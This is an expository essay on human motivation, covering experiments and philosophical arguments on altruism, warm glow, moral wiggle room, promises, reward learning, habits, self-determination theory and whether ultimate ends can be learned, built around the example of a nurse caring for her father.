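However, a daughter who chooses heavily overlapping circles probably means that she and her father are close, not that they are one person. She is looking after herself when she saves for her own old age, but not when she gives money to someone who merely resembles her. The philosopher Joshua May argues that the oneness explanation therefore fails on conceptual grounds, whatever the experiments find. Cialdini and colleagues themselves say that people do not confuse their bodies or situations with other people's. If someone knows that it is her friend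 who has lost a home, and wants her friend to have one, she wants something for another person. Close relationships also bring obligations, so ratings of "oneness" may partly reflect a sense of duty.

### How strong is the case for altruism?

The link between sympathy and helping has held up better than such small experiments would lead one to expect. A preregistered online study of 680 people, cited in the encyclopedia's entry, clearly supported it. But McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, combined experiments that used instructions like those about Janet. Asking people to stay objective reduced their sympathy, but asking them to imagine the other person's feelings did not significantly increase it compared with giving no instructions. Many of the "high-empathy" groups may therefore have felt only ordinary sympathy, while the other groups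 suppressed theirs.

In *Altruism*, Stich, Doris and Roedder (2010) find the evolutionary arguments on both sides unconvincing and are more hopeful about social psychology. The encyclopedia's entry, which draws on their chapter, credits Batson with a major advance against the theory that people help others in order to relieve their own distress. It still considers altruism unproven, partly because Batson's experiments were not designed to exclude motives that are neither selfish nor altruistic. People may treat helping as an ultimate end because a moral principle or a cultural norm requires it, or they may help out of habit, with no ultimate desire behind it.

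These possibilities weaken the case for altruism, but they do not support egoism, because none of them involves an ultimate desire for one's own good. Batson and Shaw themselves argue in *Evidence for Altruism* (1991) that people have more than one kind of motive for helping.

Research on unusually generous people also suggests that people come to help others in more than one way. Law and colleagues (2026) compared 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger with 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their donations, and 176 people from the general population. The organ donors tended to have more empathy and the effective altruists tended to reason better, and each ability independently predicted more equitable and effective giving. But these abilities don't show what motivates people to give, since someone who reasons well about charities may want to save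 lives or to be proud of her reasoning.

### Does feeling good make helping selfish?

Egoists can also appeal to rewards that experimenters can't easily control, such as a warm feeling or freedom from guilt. Sober and Wilson think this prevents psychological experiments from settling the question. They compare someone who helps for such feelings to a heroin addict who helps people because it is the only way to get heroin, and who is plainly not an altruist.

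Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations*, replies that the addict helps because he *believes* it will get him heroin. Most people who feel good after helping need not have helped because they believed it would make them feel good. Barry, in Brunero's example, wants his father to be healthy and gets a warm feeling from wanting this. The feeling may be an effect of his desire without being what he wants. To show that Barry is selfish, an egoist has to show that Barry treats his father's health, or his own concern for it, as a means to the feeling.

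The egoist could say that Barry has a further desire, to keep caring about his father because caring feels good. Brunero objects that every desire about one's own desires is self-directed by definition, so this reply makes altruism impossible at that level whatever the evidence. He dismisses the reply too quickly, because someone could cultivate concern for others in order to feel better. We might detect that aim by seeing whether the person tries to stop caring when it no longer feels good, but the good feeling alone is not evidence of it.

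The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz call altruism "non-classical" when reward has taught someone to want another person's welfare for its own sake, because the desire then has a selfish source. But experiments with toddlers suggest that rewards can also discourage helping. Children of about 18 months will leave a new toy to pick up a clothespin an adult has dropped. When Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello rewarded 20-month-olds for helping, the children became less willing to help later. That would be odd if they had been helping only for a reward, although their parents may have rewarded them for helping in the past.

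### What evolution adds

Sober and Wilson think evolutionary reasoning can settle whether people care about others for their own sake, a question experiments can't settle. They compare a parent who does whatever she believes will bring her the most pleasure and least pain with one who does whatever she believes is best for her children. The first parent will help only if believing that her child is in trouble hurts her enough. Suppose both parents always notice the trouble, but the first is hurt enough to help only nine times in ten. The second helps every time, so natural selection should favour altruistic parents like her.

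Brunero imagines a third parent, who also does whatever she believes is best for her children, but only because this feels good. She behaves exactly like the altruist, so natural selection would not favour either over the other. Sober and Wilson could answer that she would stop helping if the good feelings stopped. But psychologists could then test for that difference, so experiments could settle the question after all.

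Brunero's objection seems right. Sober and Wilson's argument still gives some reason to doubt that parents calculate their own pleasure every time a child cries, because that would be an unreliable way to look after children. But it does not show what ultimately sustains their concern.

### The warm glow of giving

Economists call the private satisfaction of giving a "warm glow". If the nurse cares only about how much money a hospice receives, she should give less when other people give more. If she cares only about the warm glow, their gifts should not affect how much she gives.

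Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, let people give to a charity. For every dollar a participant gave, the experimenters gave a dollar less, so the charity received the same total regardless. About 57% of participants gave something anyway, and the average gift was about 20% of the money they had received.

These gifts did nothing for the charity, so a desire to increase its income cannot explain them unless participants misunderstood the rules. Warm glow might explain them, but people might also give because they think they should do their share or feel awkward about keeping all the money. Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2014) found that people gave about as much when the money went back to the experimenter. They point out that Crumpler and Grossman's design therefore does not isolate warm glow.

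In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) paired each participant with a child whose home had been damaged by fire and varied how much the child would receive from other donors. They found that warm glow was weak and that concern for what the child received explained most of the giving. Economists call this concern altruism, but it could still be a means to something else, such as a clear conscience.

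### Choosing not to know

People sometimes protect their conscience by avoiding information. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang asked participants to choose between getting $6 while a stranger got $1 and both getting $5. About 74% chose the equal split.

Other participants knew they would get $6 or $5, but not which option was better for the stranger. There was an even chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, so that taking $6 was best for both of them. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't. When the payments had not been swapped, only 38% chose the equal split.

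So some people who share when they know the facts seem to want to avoid being knowingly unfair more than they want the stranger to have the money. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) found a similar result across 22 studies with 6,531 participants in *Ignorance by Choice*. About 40% avoided free information about how their choices affected others. People who learned the consequences automatically were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who could avoid finding out.

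The review also found signs that some people were just inattentive. People who chose to learn the facts were more generous than those who were given them automatically, as we would expect if some chose to learn them because they wanted to help. Concern for self-image explains part of people's fairness, but it presupposes some concern about fairness, since people who saw nothing wrong with being unfair would not mind seeing themselves that way.

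### Pretended harm

People also resist some actions that they know will hurt nobody. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) asked participants to perform pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun in the experimenter's face. They measured how much participants' blood vessels narrowed, which is a sign of stress. The vessels narrowed more when participants performed these acts, which they knew were harmless, than when they watched someone else perform such acts or made nonviolent movements that took as much effort.

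Concern for a victim can't easily explain this reaction, because there was no victim. Participants seem to have been averse to the action itself. Such an aversion could make people act as if they were following a strict rule against violence, without calculating the consequences. But it could also be an automatic response that the person does not endorse, and Kant would not have counted acting on such a response as acting from duty. Other considerations can also outweigh the aversion, since participants performed the acts when the experimenter asked them to.

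### Keeping a promise

Experiments on promises come closest to the nurse's situation. In Christoph Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), pairs of strangers exchanged messages before one of them decided whether to take less money so that the other had a good chance of winning some. Many promised to be generous if they got to decide. Before the decision, Vanberg gave some deciders a new partner, who had received a promise from somebody else and did not know about the switch.

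People were more generous to a partner they had personally made a promise to than to a new partner, although both had the same grounds for expecting money. If people kept promises only to avoid disappointing someone, the switch should have made no difference. *Promises and Expectations* (Ederer and Stremitzer, 2017) found that expectations matter too. People who had made a promise behaved more generously when they thought their partner was counting on it.

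The nurse may therefore visit her father both because he is expecting her and because she gave him her word. The second reason is close to what Sen called commitment, although she might also keep her word so that she can think well of herself. Even if keeping her promise is one of her ultimate ends, she may still give it up for a large enough gain, since some of Vanberg's participants made a promise and then broke it for money.

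## How people come to want what they want

Nobody is born wanting to keep promises, so if the nurse now wants to keep hers for its own sake, she must have acquired that want. The process that gave it to her may have been increasing some quantity, even if she is not doing so herself.

### Learning what food is worth

Rats have to learn how much a particular food is worth to them when they are hungry and when they are full, even though hunger looks like the simplest case of wanting. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes an experiment in which Bernard Balleine taught hungry rats to press a lever for food. Balleine then let some of them eat until they were full and gave all the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivered food. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When the lever delivered food again, the full rats stopped pressing after a few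 trials.

Rats that were full did press less from the start if Balleine had already let them eat that food while full. He and Anthony Dickinson call this incentive learning, in which an animal learns what a food is worth in a given bodily state by eating it in that state. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, found much the same with thirst. They let some rats try a flavoured drink while thirsty and others while not thirsty, then trained them all to press a lever for it when they had plenty of water. Making the rats thirsty later increased their pressing only if they had already tried the drink while thirsty. The other thirsty rats pressed no more than rats with plenty of water, but they caught up once the lever started delivering the drink again.

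Robert Rescorla questioned whether animals always need this experience. He taught rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, and then made them ill once after one of the foods. They worked less for that food without having tasted it again. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found that whether animals need the experience depends on how close the action is to the food. Their rats had to perform two actions in sequence to get sugar water. After being made ill, the rats cut back on the second action straight away, but on the first only if they had tasted the sugar water again.

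This may also explain why rats ran to a salt lever the first time they lacked salt. The lever signalled that salt was about to arrive, and the rats did not have to press it to get the salt. If so, a bodily need directly changes how attractive an animal finds things close to the food, while actions further from the food depend on what the animal remembers. A full rat that keeps pressing may still be choosing the action it values most, but its estimate of that action's value is out of date.

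### Keeping a balance

Animals can also lose their appetite for one food but not for others. According to the commentary *Cafeteria diet impairs expression of sensory-specific satiety and stimulus-outcome learning*, mice, rats and primates that have filled up on one food choose a different one, and animals gain weight faster on a varied diet than on a single food. Hunger is therefore not a single need that all foods reduce equally.

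Homeostatic models treat reward as progress towards a set point, such as a healthy level of food or water in the body. In the version Juechems and Summerfield discuss, an animal's needs are like coordinates on a map, and the reward for eating or drinking is how much closer it brings the animal to the set point. If an animal is short of 3 units of food and 3 of water, its distance from the set point is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, by Pythagoras' theorem.

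| The animal is short of | It gets | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 food and 3 water | 2 food | 4.24 | 3.16 | 1.08 |
| 3 food and 3 water | 1 food and 1 water | 4.24 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 3 water only | 2 food | 3 | 3.61 | −0.61 |

The same two units of food have a value of 1.08 for a hungry animal and a negative value for one that has eaten enough. This is still optimisation, because minimising a distance is the same as maximising its negative, but it has a natural stopping point. It is also compatible with incentive learning, because an animal's bodily state could determine how rewarding the food is when it eats, while the animal still has to learn this before it can plan accordingly.

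Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn set points for things like financial stability, professional status and moral worth. The nurse might visit her father until she feels she has done enough for him this week, and then be glad to work a shift. This is plausible, but how people acquire a set point for moral worth is much less clear than how they acquire one for water.

### When a means becomes an end

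Some wants may start as means to something else and outlast it. In an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, which Rigoli also describes, rats learned that a visual signal came before sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with a drug that made the rats sick. When the rats were later given a lever that produced the signal but no sugar water, they pressed it.

Rigoli concludes that the rats had come to want the signal for its own sake. They can hardly have been pressing out of habit, because the lever was new. But the conclusion also requires that the rats no longer wanted the sugar water, and Balleine's experiments suggest that an animal may have to taste a food again after an illness before it stops working for that food.

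Wanting the signals that come before rewards, such as money, could save effort. Someone who treats money as worth having doesn't need to imagine everything she might buy before deciding whether to earn some. Learning to want signals in this way looks like optimisation, since a signal's value depends on the rewards that have followed it. But once she wants the signal itself, she may keep pursuing it after it stops leading to those rewards. Experiments show that such wants usually fade if no reward follows, although they may return in a new setting.

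The nurse's parents may have praised her for keeping promises until she wanted to keep them anyway. Rigoli is cautious about extending the theory to anything so abstract. He imagines someone who has learned through approval to attend religious services, wear traditional clothes and defer to his parents. This person might infer that respecting tradition matters, and then apply that aim in situations where nobody has ever rewarded him. Researchers have yet to test whether people form abstract ends in this way.

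### Habits

An action can also continue after the want that led to it has gone. To test for this, researchers train rats to press a lever for food and then make the food unattractive. Rats with moderate training press less. After long training they keep pressing, which suggests that they are responding to their surroundings out of habit rather than trying to get the food, and so aren't choosing the option they value most.

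Researchers have found it much harder to show this in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had participants press keys for snacks for one day or three, then eat one of the snacks until they no longer found it appealing. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack, while the one-day group cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce such an effect, two of them with Tricomi's task. In another of the five, students learned to press pedals in response to signals to avoid electric shocks. After the researchers disconnected one of the electrodes, students who had practised 33 times with each signal were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that shock than students who had practised twice.

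Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that people who keep pressing for a snack often still want it, perhaps to eat later. They used money instead of snacks and told 107 students that one of the rewards would now cost them money. Students pressed much less for that reward whether they had trained for one day or three. Those who cut back least tended to rate it as less unpleasant, so some had probably misunderstood the instructions. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that a different test, in which responding prevents the reward, also failed to detect new habits in people.

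Practice seems to affect people's first impulses. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, Oh and Collins (2025) taught participants which keys moved a figure through a maze, with either 200 or 600 practice trials, and then swapped some of the keys. Participants with more practice more often slipped into using the old keys, but mainly in the first second and a half. By two or three seconds, the difference had largely disappeared.

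This fits the nurse's trip to her father's old address, since she gets on the wrong bus while thinking about something else and gets off when she notices. It gives less support to the idea that habit alone keeps people doing things they no longer want. If the nurse takes an extra shift every week and has days to think about each one, she probably still wants something from it.

### Wants that come from other people

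People can also come to want things by watching others. Rigoli describes a study in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc each time they answered correctly. At first the discs made no difference to how well they did. The children then watched others receive discs, without being able to see what those children were doing. When they returned to a task, the discs improved their performance.

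The children had never been able to exchange the discs for anything, so Rigoli thinks they came to want the discs as an end by seeing others get them. He considers this study and similar ones the best evidence that people copy ends and not just behaviour. But the children may have assumed that the discs were useful, or wanted what the others had.

Evidence from adults is more ambiguous. In one study, people chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. They then made the same kind of choice for a partner, learning after each one what the partner would have preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their choices had moved towards the partner's. They may have taken on the partner's preference, or the partner's agreement may have felt like approval and rewarded them for choosing the same way. In another study, reading about someone trying to earn money made participants pursue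 money more, but only if they already cared about money.

If people do copy other people's goals, they don't have to work out first whether those goals would be good to have. Rigoli suggests that copying evolved because people with shared aims cooperate more easily, so natural selection may have done the optimising rather than the person who copies.

### From outside pressure to endorsement

Wants that begin with approval are harder to classify, because a girl whose parents praise her for keeping promises may want only the praise. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which describes how a person can gradually adopt an outside demand as their own. The theory distinguishes four forms of motivation, which we can apply to the nurse's childhood.

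| Form of motivation | Why she keeps a promise |
|---|---|
| External regulation | Her parents will punish her if she breaks it |
| Introjected regulation | She would feel guilty or ashamed if she broke it |
| Identified regulation | She thinks it matters that people can rely on her |
| Integrated regulation | Being reliable fits with her other values and her sense of who she is |

Deci and Ryan do not think everyone passes through these stages in order. They also distinguish all four from intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. The nurse could fully endorse keeping her promise and still find the evening dull.

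In 1994 Deci and colleagues studied how this change happens by giving students a boring task, pressing a key whenever a light appeared on a screen. They varied whether the experimenter explained why the task was useful, acknowledged that it was dull, and avoided pressuring the students. Students who received at least two of these three supports later spent more time on the task when they were free to stop. The longer these students continued, the more useful and interesting they tended to say it was. Among students with less support, those who continued longer tended to report less interest and less sense of choice, as if they were making themselves do it.

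These forms of motivation are also linked to different outcomes outside the laboratory. *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes* (Howard et al., 2021) combined studies of more than 200,000 students. Identified motivation was especially closely linked to persistence. Introjected motivation was linked to persistence too, but also to anxiety, while external motivation was linked to lower well-being and not to persistence. Most such studies are correlational, so the explanation may instead be that students who already do well find it easier to see the point of studying.

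The first form is easy to describe as minimising punishment, and the second as minimising guilt. Identified regulation is harder to describe as minimising something unpleasant, because the nurse would still have her reason to visit her father if she could take a pill that prevented guilt. We can give that reason a weight and say that she maximises the total, but self-determination theory explains how the reason became her own and doesn't explain how much weight it has.

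### What payment does to interest

Rewarding a child for drawing can make her like drawing less, which would not happen if people simply came to like whatever accompanies a reward. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) found this effect in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, a study of 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw in order to win a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon, some received the certificate as a surprise, and the rest got nothing. A week or two later, the researchers put the pens out during free play and recorded how much of their time the children spent drawing.

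| Group | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Expected the certificate | 8.6% |
| Got it as a surprise | 18.1% |
| Got no certificate | 16.7% |

Receiving a certificate did not in itself reduce how much the children drew, since those who got it as a surprise drew as much as those who got nothing. Lepper and colleagues thought the children who expected a certificate came to see drawing as something they did to get one.

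To explain why these children drew only half as much, reward learning needs an extra assumption, such as a change in how rewarding the drawing itself is. Disappointment at getting no more certificates would not be enough. Suppose drawing is worth 1 to a child and the certificate adds another 1. When the certificates stop, prediction errors should bring the value of drawing back down from 2 to 1, where it is for children who never got a certificate, but no lower.

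A brain-imaging study by Kou Murayama and colleagues (2010) suggests that such a change can happen. Participants tried to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds, and some of them earned money for succeeding. Once the payments ended, those who had earned money played less in their free time than those who never had. Their striatum was also less active when they succeeded.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan's 1999 meta-analysis of 128 experiments found that tangible rewards often reduce people's interest in an activity. Rewards for taking part reduced the time people later chose to spend on the activity by 0.40 standard deviations, and rewards for doing well reduced it by 0.28. Praise increased it by 0.33. Tangible rewards tended to reduce interest more in children than in university students. Deci and colleagues attribute the difference between rewards and praise to people experiencing rewards as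 controlling and praise as a sign of their competence.

However, a reward that reduces later interest may not reduce current performance. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) combined 183 studies and found that people with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not they had incentives. Intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of people's work, while incentives better predicted the quantity. Kim, Gerhart and Fang (2022), in *Do Financial Incentives Help or Harm Performance in Interesting Tasks?*, found that on average pay improved performance even on interesting tasks. These findings are compatible with Lepper's, because a child who is promised a certificate may draw many pictures at the time and still lose interest later.

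Money can also change what people think they owe each other. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes picked up their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for being more than ten minutes late. Lateness in those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine. The fine may have made parents feel that they were buying extra time rather than imposing on the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that the fine showed parents that nothing worse would happen to them. On that explanation, parents learned about the consequences of being late, and their motives stayed the same.

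### Goals that create their own rewards

Setting a goal can make something rewarding straight away, even if it has never been linked to pleasure or approval. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) had students learn by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. Sometimes a correct answer earned a point. At other times it produced an abstract pattern that the screen had just labelled "Goal", while a wrong answer produced one labelled "Nongoal".

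Students learned from the patterns, though less well than from points. They learned less as the number of goal patterns in a block rose from one to four, even though only one mattered at a time. In a second experiment, each block had four goal shapes. Sometimes a single feature, such as being purple, identified all the goals. At other times students had to consider colour, shape and filling together. They learned better when one feature was enough, although they saw each goal equally often in both conditions.

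Molinaro and Collins conclude that people try to reduce their goals to a simple rule for recognising success (a "compressed reward function"). This leaves more working memory free for learning how to succeed. They tested this in six experiments.

Students could have learned from the patterns without finding them rewarding, because the goal pattern also showed that they had pressed the right key. But in one experiment, which kept the same goal patterns throughout, students started with no preference between the goal patterns and the others and came to prefer the goal patterns over time. This suggests that the goal patterns did acquire some value.

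If so, a person first adopts a goal, and the goal then determines what counts as a reward, which is the reverse of the order in reward learning. She can then optimise, but the quantity she increases exists only because she adopted that goal. Molinaro and Collins connect this with what philosophers call value capture, in which people replace a rich value with a simple measure of it. The nurse may want to look after her father and reduce this to visiting him every Thursday, because that is easy to check. She could then visit every Thursday and still miss that he needs someone to take him to the doctor on Tuesdays.

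### Choosing the hard way

Children at play often choose goals that make things harder for themselves. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz with four- and five-year-olds. In one, pencils were attached to a wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump. Most children took an easy one when an adult told them to fetch a pencil, but they tended to jump for a high one when the adult suggested playing a game to get it. In another experiment, a box of stickers stood at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Children who were told to get the stickers all walked straight to the box, but most of those who were told to play followed the spiral.

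A fondness for jumping doesn't fully explain this, since children who were just fetching a pencil could have jumped too. The suggestion to play seems to have changed the children's goal, and if the new goal was to get a high pencil, jumping was an efficient way to do it. But they may also have guessed that an adult who suggests a game doesn't want them to take the easy pencil.

Adults adopt arbitrary goals as well. Gershman mentions Bruce Masters, who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. Gershman proposes that people choose goals by a single quantity, the total prediction error they can expect from pursuing them:

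expected surprise = value of pursuing the goal − value the person currently expects from it

Suppose reaching a pencil is worth 1 to a child. She can always reach the low pencil and knows it, so its expected surprise is 1 − 1 = 0. If another pencil is far too high and she knows that too, the result is 0 − 0 = 0. But if she would reach a third pencil by jumping 70% of the time and expects to reach it only 40% of the time, the result is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so she should choose that one. Once she has mastered the jump, the surprise disappears and she should look for something else. This fits evidence that people prefer tasks on which they are improving, and it may help explain why they tire of things they used to enjoy.

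It is hard to see how a child could expect to do better than she expects, because if she could foresee her success, she should already have raised her estimate. Gershman's formula avoids this problem by holding the current estimate fixed, so the child needs some other way to tell that she will improve, such as knowing that she usually gets better at new games. Gershman leaves open whether the theory can predict which goals people choose.

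Expected surprise also can't explain why the nurse keeps visiting her father on Thursdays, when she knows exactly what the evening will be like. Gershman allows for such cases by giving some weight to value as well as surprise. But in his model, value comes from reaching a goal the person has already chosen, so the nurse values keeping her promise only once she has made that her goal.

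## Can ultimate ends change, and by what standard?

A head injury might make the nurse stop caring about her promises, but she would not have learned anything from it. To learn that one ultimate end is better than another, she seems to need a standard for comparing them. If she has one, then meeting that standard seems to have been her real ultimate end all along.

De Font-Reaulx's puzzle of reward raises the same problem. Reward has to be simple enough to teach a newborn and also be what a thoughtful adult ultimately tries to achieve. Sweetness could teach a baby, and an adult might devote her life to the truth, but it is hard to find one thing that meets both requirements.

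### Inborn rewards

One answer is that reward stays the same throughout life. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, describes a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain things as valuable when learning. Food, sex and some social interactions are rewards in this sense, but books, sports and particular friendships are things people have to learn to value. On this view, the innate values are the most fundamental, and the learned values depend on a person's circumstances.

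De Font-Reaulx objects that this view makes love and science means to primitive rewards. It also implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced the signal. A nativist could accept Turner's point that reward shapes what people want without being what they want, but then reward does only the first of the two jobs.

A longer list of innate rewards helps a little. Butlin notes that progress in learning may be rewarding in itself, which would bring science closer to the things people innately value. But he also points out that people may learn values through several systems. If each has its own reward function, no single function is fundamental.

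### Acquired goals

Another answer is that reward is achieving whatever a person has come to want for its own sake, such as her children's happiness. This fits adults better, but it doesn't explain what standard guided her when she acquired those goals. Juechems and Summerfield, who treat reward as progress towards a goal, concede that their account becomes circular if people also choose goals for the reward they bring. They say they don't know how people set goals, but suspect that the process is partly arbitrary and related to a person's sense of who she is.

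Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, combines the two answers. He proposes that people choose an ultimate value by how well it serves their innate ones, and then pursue it as an end in itself. His example is Alexander the Great choosing between conquest, philosophy and luxury. The table gives, for three settings, the chance that each way of life will bring Alexander something innately rewarding, such as admiration.

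| Setting | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | Charge the enemy: 0.9 | Flee: 0.2 | Flee: 0.2 |
| Palace | Rally the nobles: 0.4 | Talk to philosophers: 0.4 | Drink: 0.6 |
| Public square | Parade: 0.9 | Talk to philosophers: 0.5 | Court women: 0.3 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

If Alexander starts with no favourite and expects to be in each setting equally often, he should choose conquest. On Rigoli's theory, he will then pursue conquest even in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding.

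This explains how an innate standard could produce an end that is no longer a means. It is less clear what happens if the standard stops favouring that end. Suppose Alexander's soldiers tire of him, and the chance of reward from charging or parading drops to 0.1, so conquest now averages 0.2. If he gives it up for that reason, he seems to have wanted it as a means after all. If he carries on, he has an end he would not choose again by the standard that produced it.

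### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own answer separates reward signals from value, treating the signals only as evidence of it. The brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the light. Similarly, when the nurse spends an evening with her father, her brain uses the resulting reward signal to estimate how much *basic value* such evenings have. Basic value is a hidden quantity that her mind tries both to estimate and to obtain. The signal can therefore be simple enough for a baby to have, even if the value it indicates is not.

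On this view, the nurse has no ultimate ends in the usual sense, apart from basic value. Her wish for money and her wish to keep her word both rest on estimates of the same quantity. If she comes to care more about keeping her word, only her estimate of that quantity has changed. De Font-Reaulx says in *The Pursuit of Value* that rational agents no more determine an option's value than its weight.

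That comparison also explains why a rational person would not want an artificial reward signal. Someone trying to lose weight gains nothing by tampering with her bathroom scales. But many drug users know that the drug causes the feeling and still take it. The theory therefore describes addiction less well than it describes how a rational person would treat a false signal.

Signals can also mislead when nobody has tampered with them. Suppose a salad has a basic value of 4 and a cake has 2. If the signals are noisy but right on average, a person who eats both often enough will learn the correct values. If sugar adds 3 to every signal from the cake, her estimate for cake will approach 5, and eating more cake will make her more confident in this wrong estimate. De Font-Reaulx accepts that learning fails when signals are biased in this way.

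She could correct the bias if she knew about it. Lorell, discussing a similar view online, gives the example of eating ant larvae. Someone who feels disgusted can attribute the feeling to an inborn aversion to having ants in the mouth, so the disgust is weak evidence of how much they value the dish. In the same way, a wet pavement is weaker evidence of rain if the sprinklers are on.

But such corrections depend on other estimates of value. Reading about calories makes a doughnut less attractive only to someone who already values her health or her figure. If biased signals produced that estimate too, she might never find out. De Font-Reaulx doesn't say what would make an estimate of basic value correct, because he defines basic value only by its role in the mind. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness, and points out that we could explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy.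 That is reasonable in a theory of motivation, but it means the nurse can believe she has found a better end even if no fact makes one end better than another.

### Can an objective be learned?

In his 2026 talk on moral responsibility, Sripada argues that the objective which guides learning cannot itself be learned. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses an earlier form of the argument, with roots in Aristotle and Hume. It goes roughly like this:

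1. To learn, a person has to adjust something in response to feedback about how well she is doing.
2. Such feedback requires a standard of doing well.
3. If she adjusts an end to meet some further standard, the end was only a means to meeting that standard.
4. Therefore, she cannot learn an ultimate end.

The chess program AlphaZero illustrates the third step. It learned to value its queen because keeping the queen usually helps it win, and it will sacrifice the queen when that wins the game. It could not similarly learn that winning is unimportant.

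The third step is doubtful for people, because the standard that shapes a person's wants can differ from what the person wants. On Sripada's own account of attachment, another boy with the same innate tastes as the Detroit Lions fan could become attached to a different team, and each boy would then want his own team to win for its own sake. Sripada thinks people cannot acquire the innate basis for such attachments through learning. So the argument shows that some standard has to stay fixed, but not that a person's ultimate ends do.

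Sripada concludes that no reinforcement learner is truly responsible for anything. An agent that gets a reward of 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes might choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will choose the cheese. If a person's reward function favoured cruelty in the same way, she couldn't knowingly and competently choose kindness instead, and she couldn't learn a different reward function. Sripada therefore thinks she would not be truly responsible for her cruelty. Whether this applies to people depends on whether they are reinforcement learners, which he leaves open.

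He considers several ways out:

- **Chance.** If the agent sometimes chose at random, it would be less predictable but no more responsible.
- **Moral reasoning.** Someone whose reward comes from doing whatever morality requires could reason her way from deceit to honesty. Someone whose reward comes from serving her own interests could follow the same reasoning and remain unmoved.
- **Convergence.** Two people who start with different beliefs will eventually agree if they see enough evidence and neither has ruled anything out. People with different rewards might seem likely to converge on the right aims too. Sripada answers that starting beliefs correspond to starting estimates of value. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy, which evidence does not change.

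These replies are convincing about reward functions but less so about responsibility. We often praise a person who could not bring herself to be cruel, so being unable to choose otherwise may not excuse anyone. In de Font-Reaulx's theory, basic value is also fixed, but the cruel person's reward signals may have misled her about it, and she could discover this if she had other evidence.

### Making a vague end precise

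Petersen suggests that people can learn an ultimate end if it starts out vague. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. Either he replaced one ultimate end with another, or he wanted happiness all along and found out what it involved. On the second description, he learned something about his end without needing a higher one.

To make a vague end precise, a person has to decide how much each of its parts matters. Petersen invents some scores for the case of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia.

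| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

If research counts for 50%, comfort for 30% and culture for 20%, Harvard wins by 6.7 to 6.1. If the weights are instead 30%, 30% and 40%, Columbia wins by 6.9 to 6.1. Petersen thinks some weights must be better than others, because otherwise it would make no sense to agonise over the choice. He proposes that people look for the weights that fit best with everything else they want and believe, as a couple might try out wedding seating plans until as many guests as possible get on.

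Petersen admits that coherence then becomes the fixed goal that nobody can learn. It is also a weak standard, because Raiffa's wants would fit together well whether he moved to Harvard and gradually lost interest in culture or stayed at Columbia and lost interest in research.

Ends might also change without any standard for ranking them. Hamidi and Deacon suggest that patterns of brain activity, perhaps including reward functions, could copy themselves with variations and compete within one lifetime. An organism need only be good enough to survive and reproduce, not the best possible. If ends spread similarly, a person could keep any that let her get by. Hamidi and Deacon describe models in which brain activity evolves like this, but these models are far from showing that people acquire their ends this way.

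### Choosing goals by surprise

Gershman's theory, on which people choose goals by how much positive surprise they can expect, seems to let them choose their own rewards. He writes the expected surprise as

*U* = *V* − *V̂*,

where *V* is the value of pursuing a goal and *V̂* (read "V-hat") is the person's current estimate of that value.

The formula comes from adding up prediction errors. Suppose the nurse wants to swim a length of the pool, and reaching the far end is worth 1 to her. She will manage it, so *V* is 1, but she gives herself only a 40% chance, so *V̂* is 0.4. Halfway along, she raises her estimate to 0.6, which is a prediction error of 0.2. When she touches the wall she gets 1 instead of 0.6, an error of 0.4. The errors add up to 0.6, which is 1 − 0.4. Her estimate halfway doesn't affect the total, because any increase in the first error reduces the second by the same amount.

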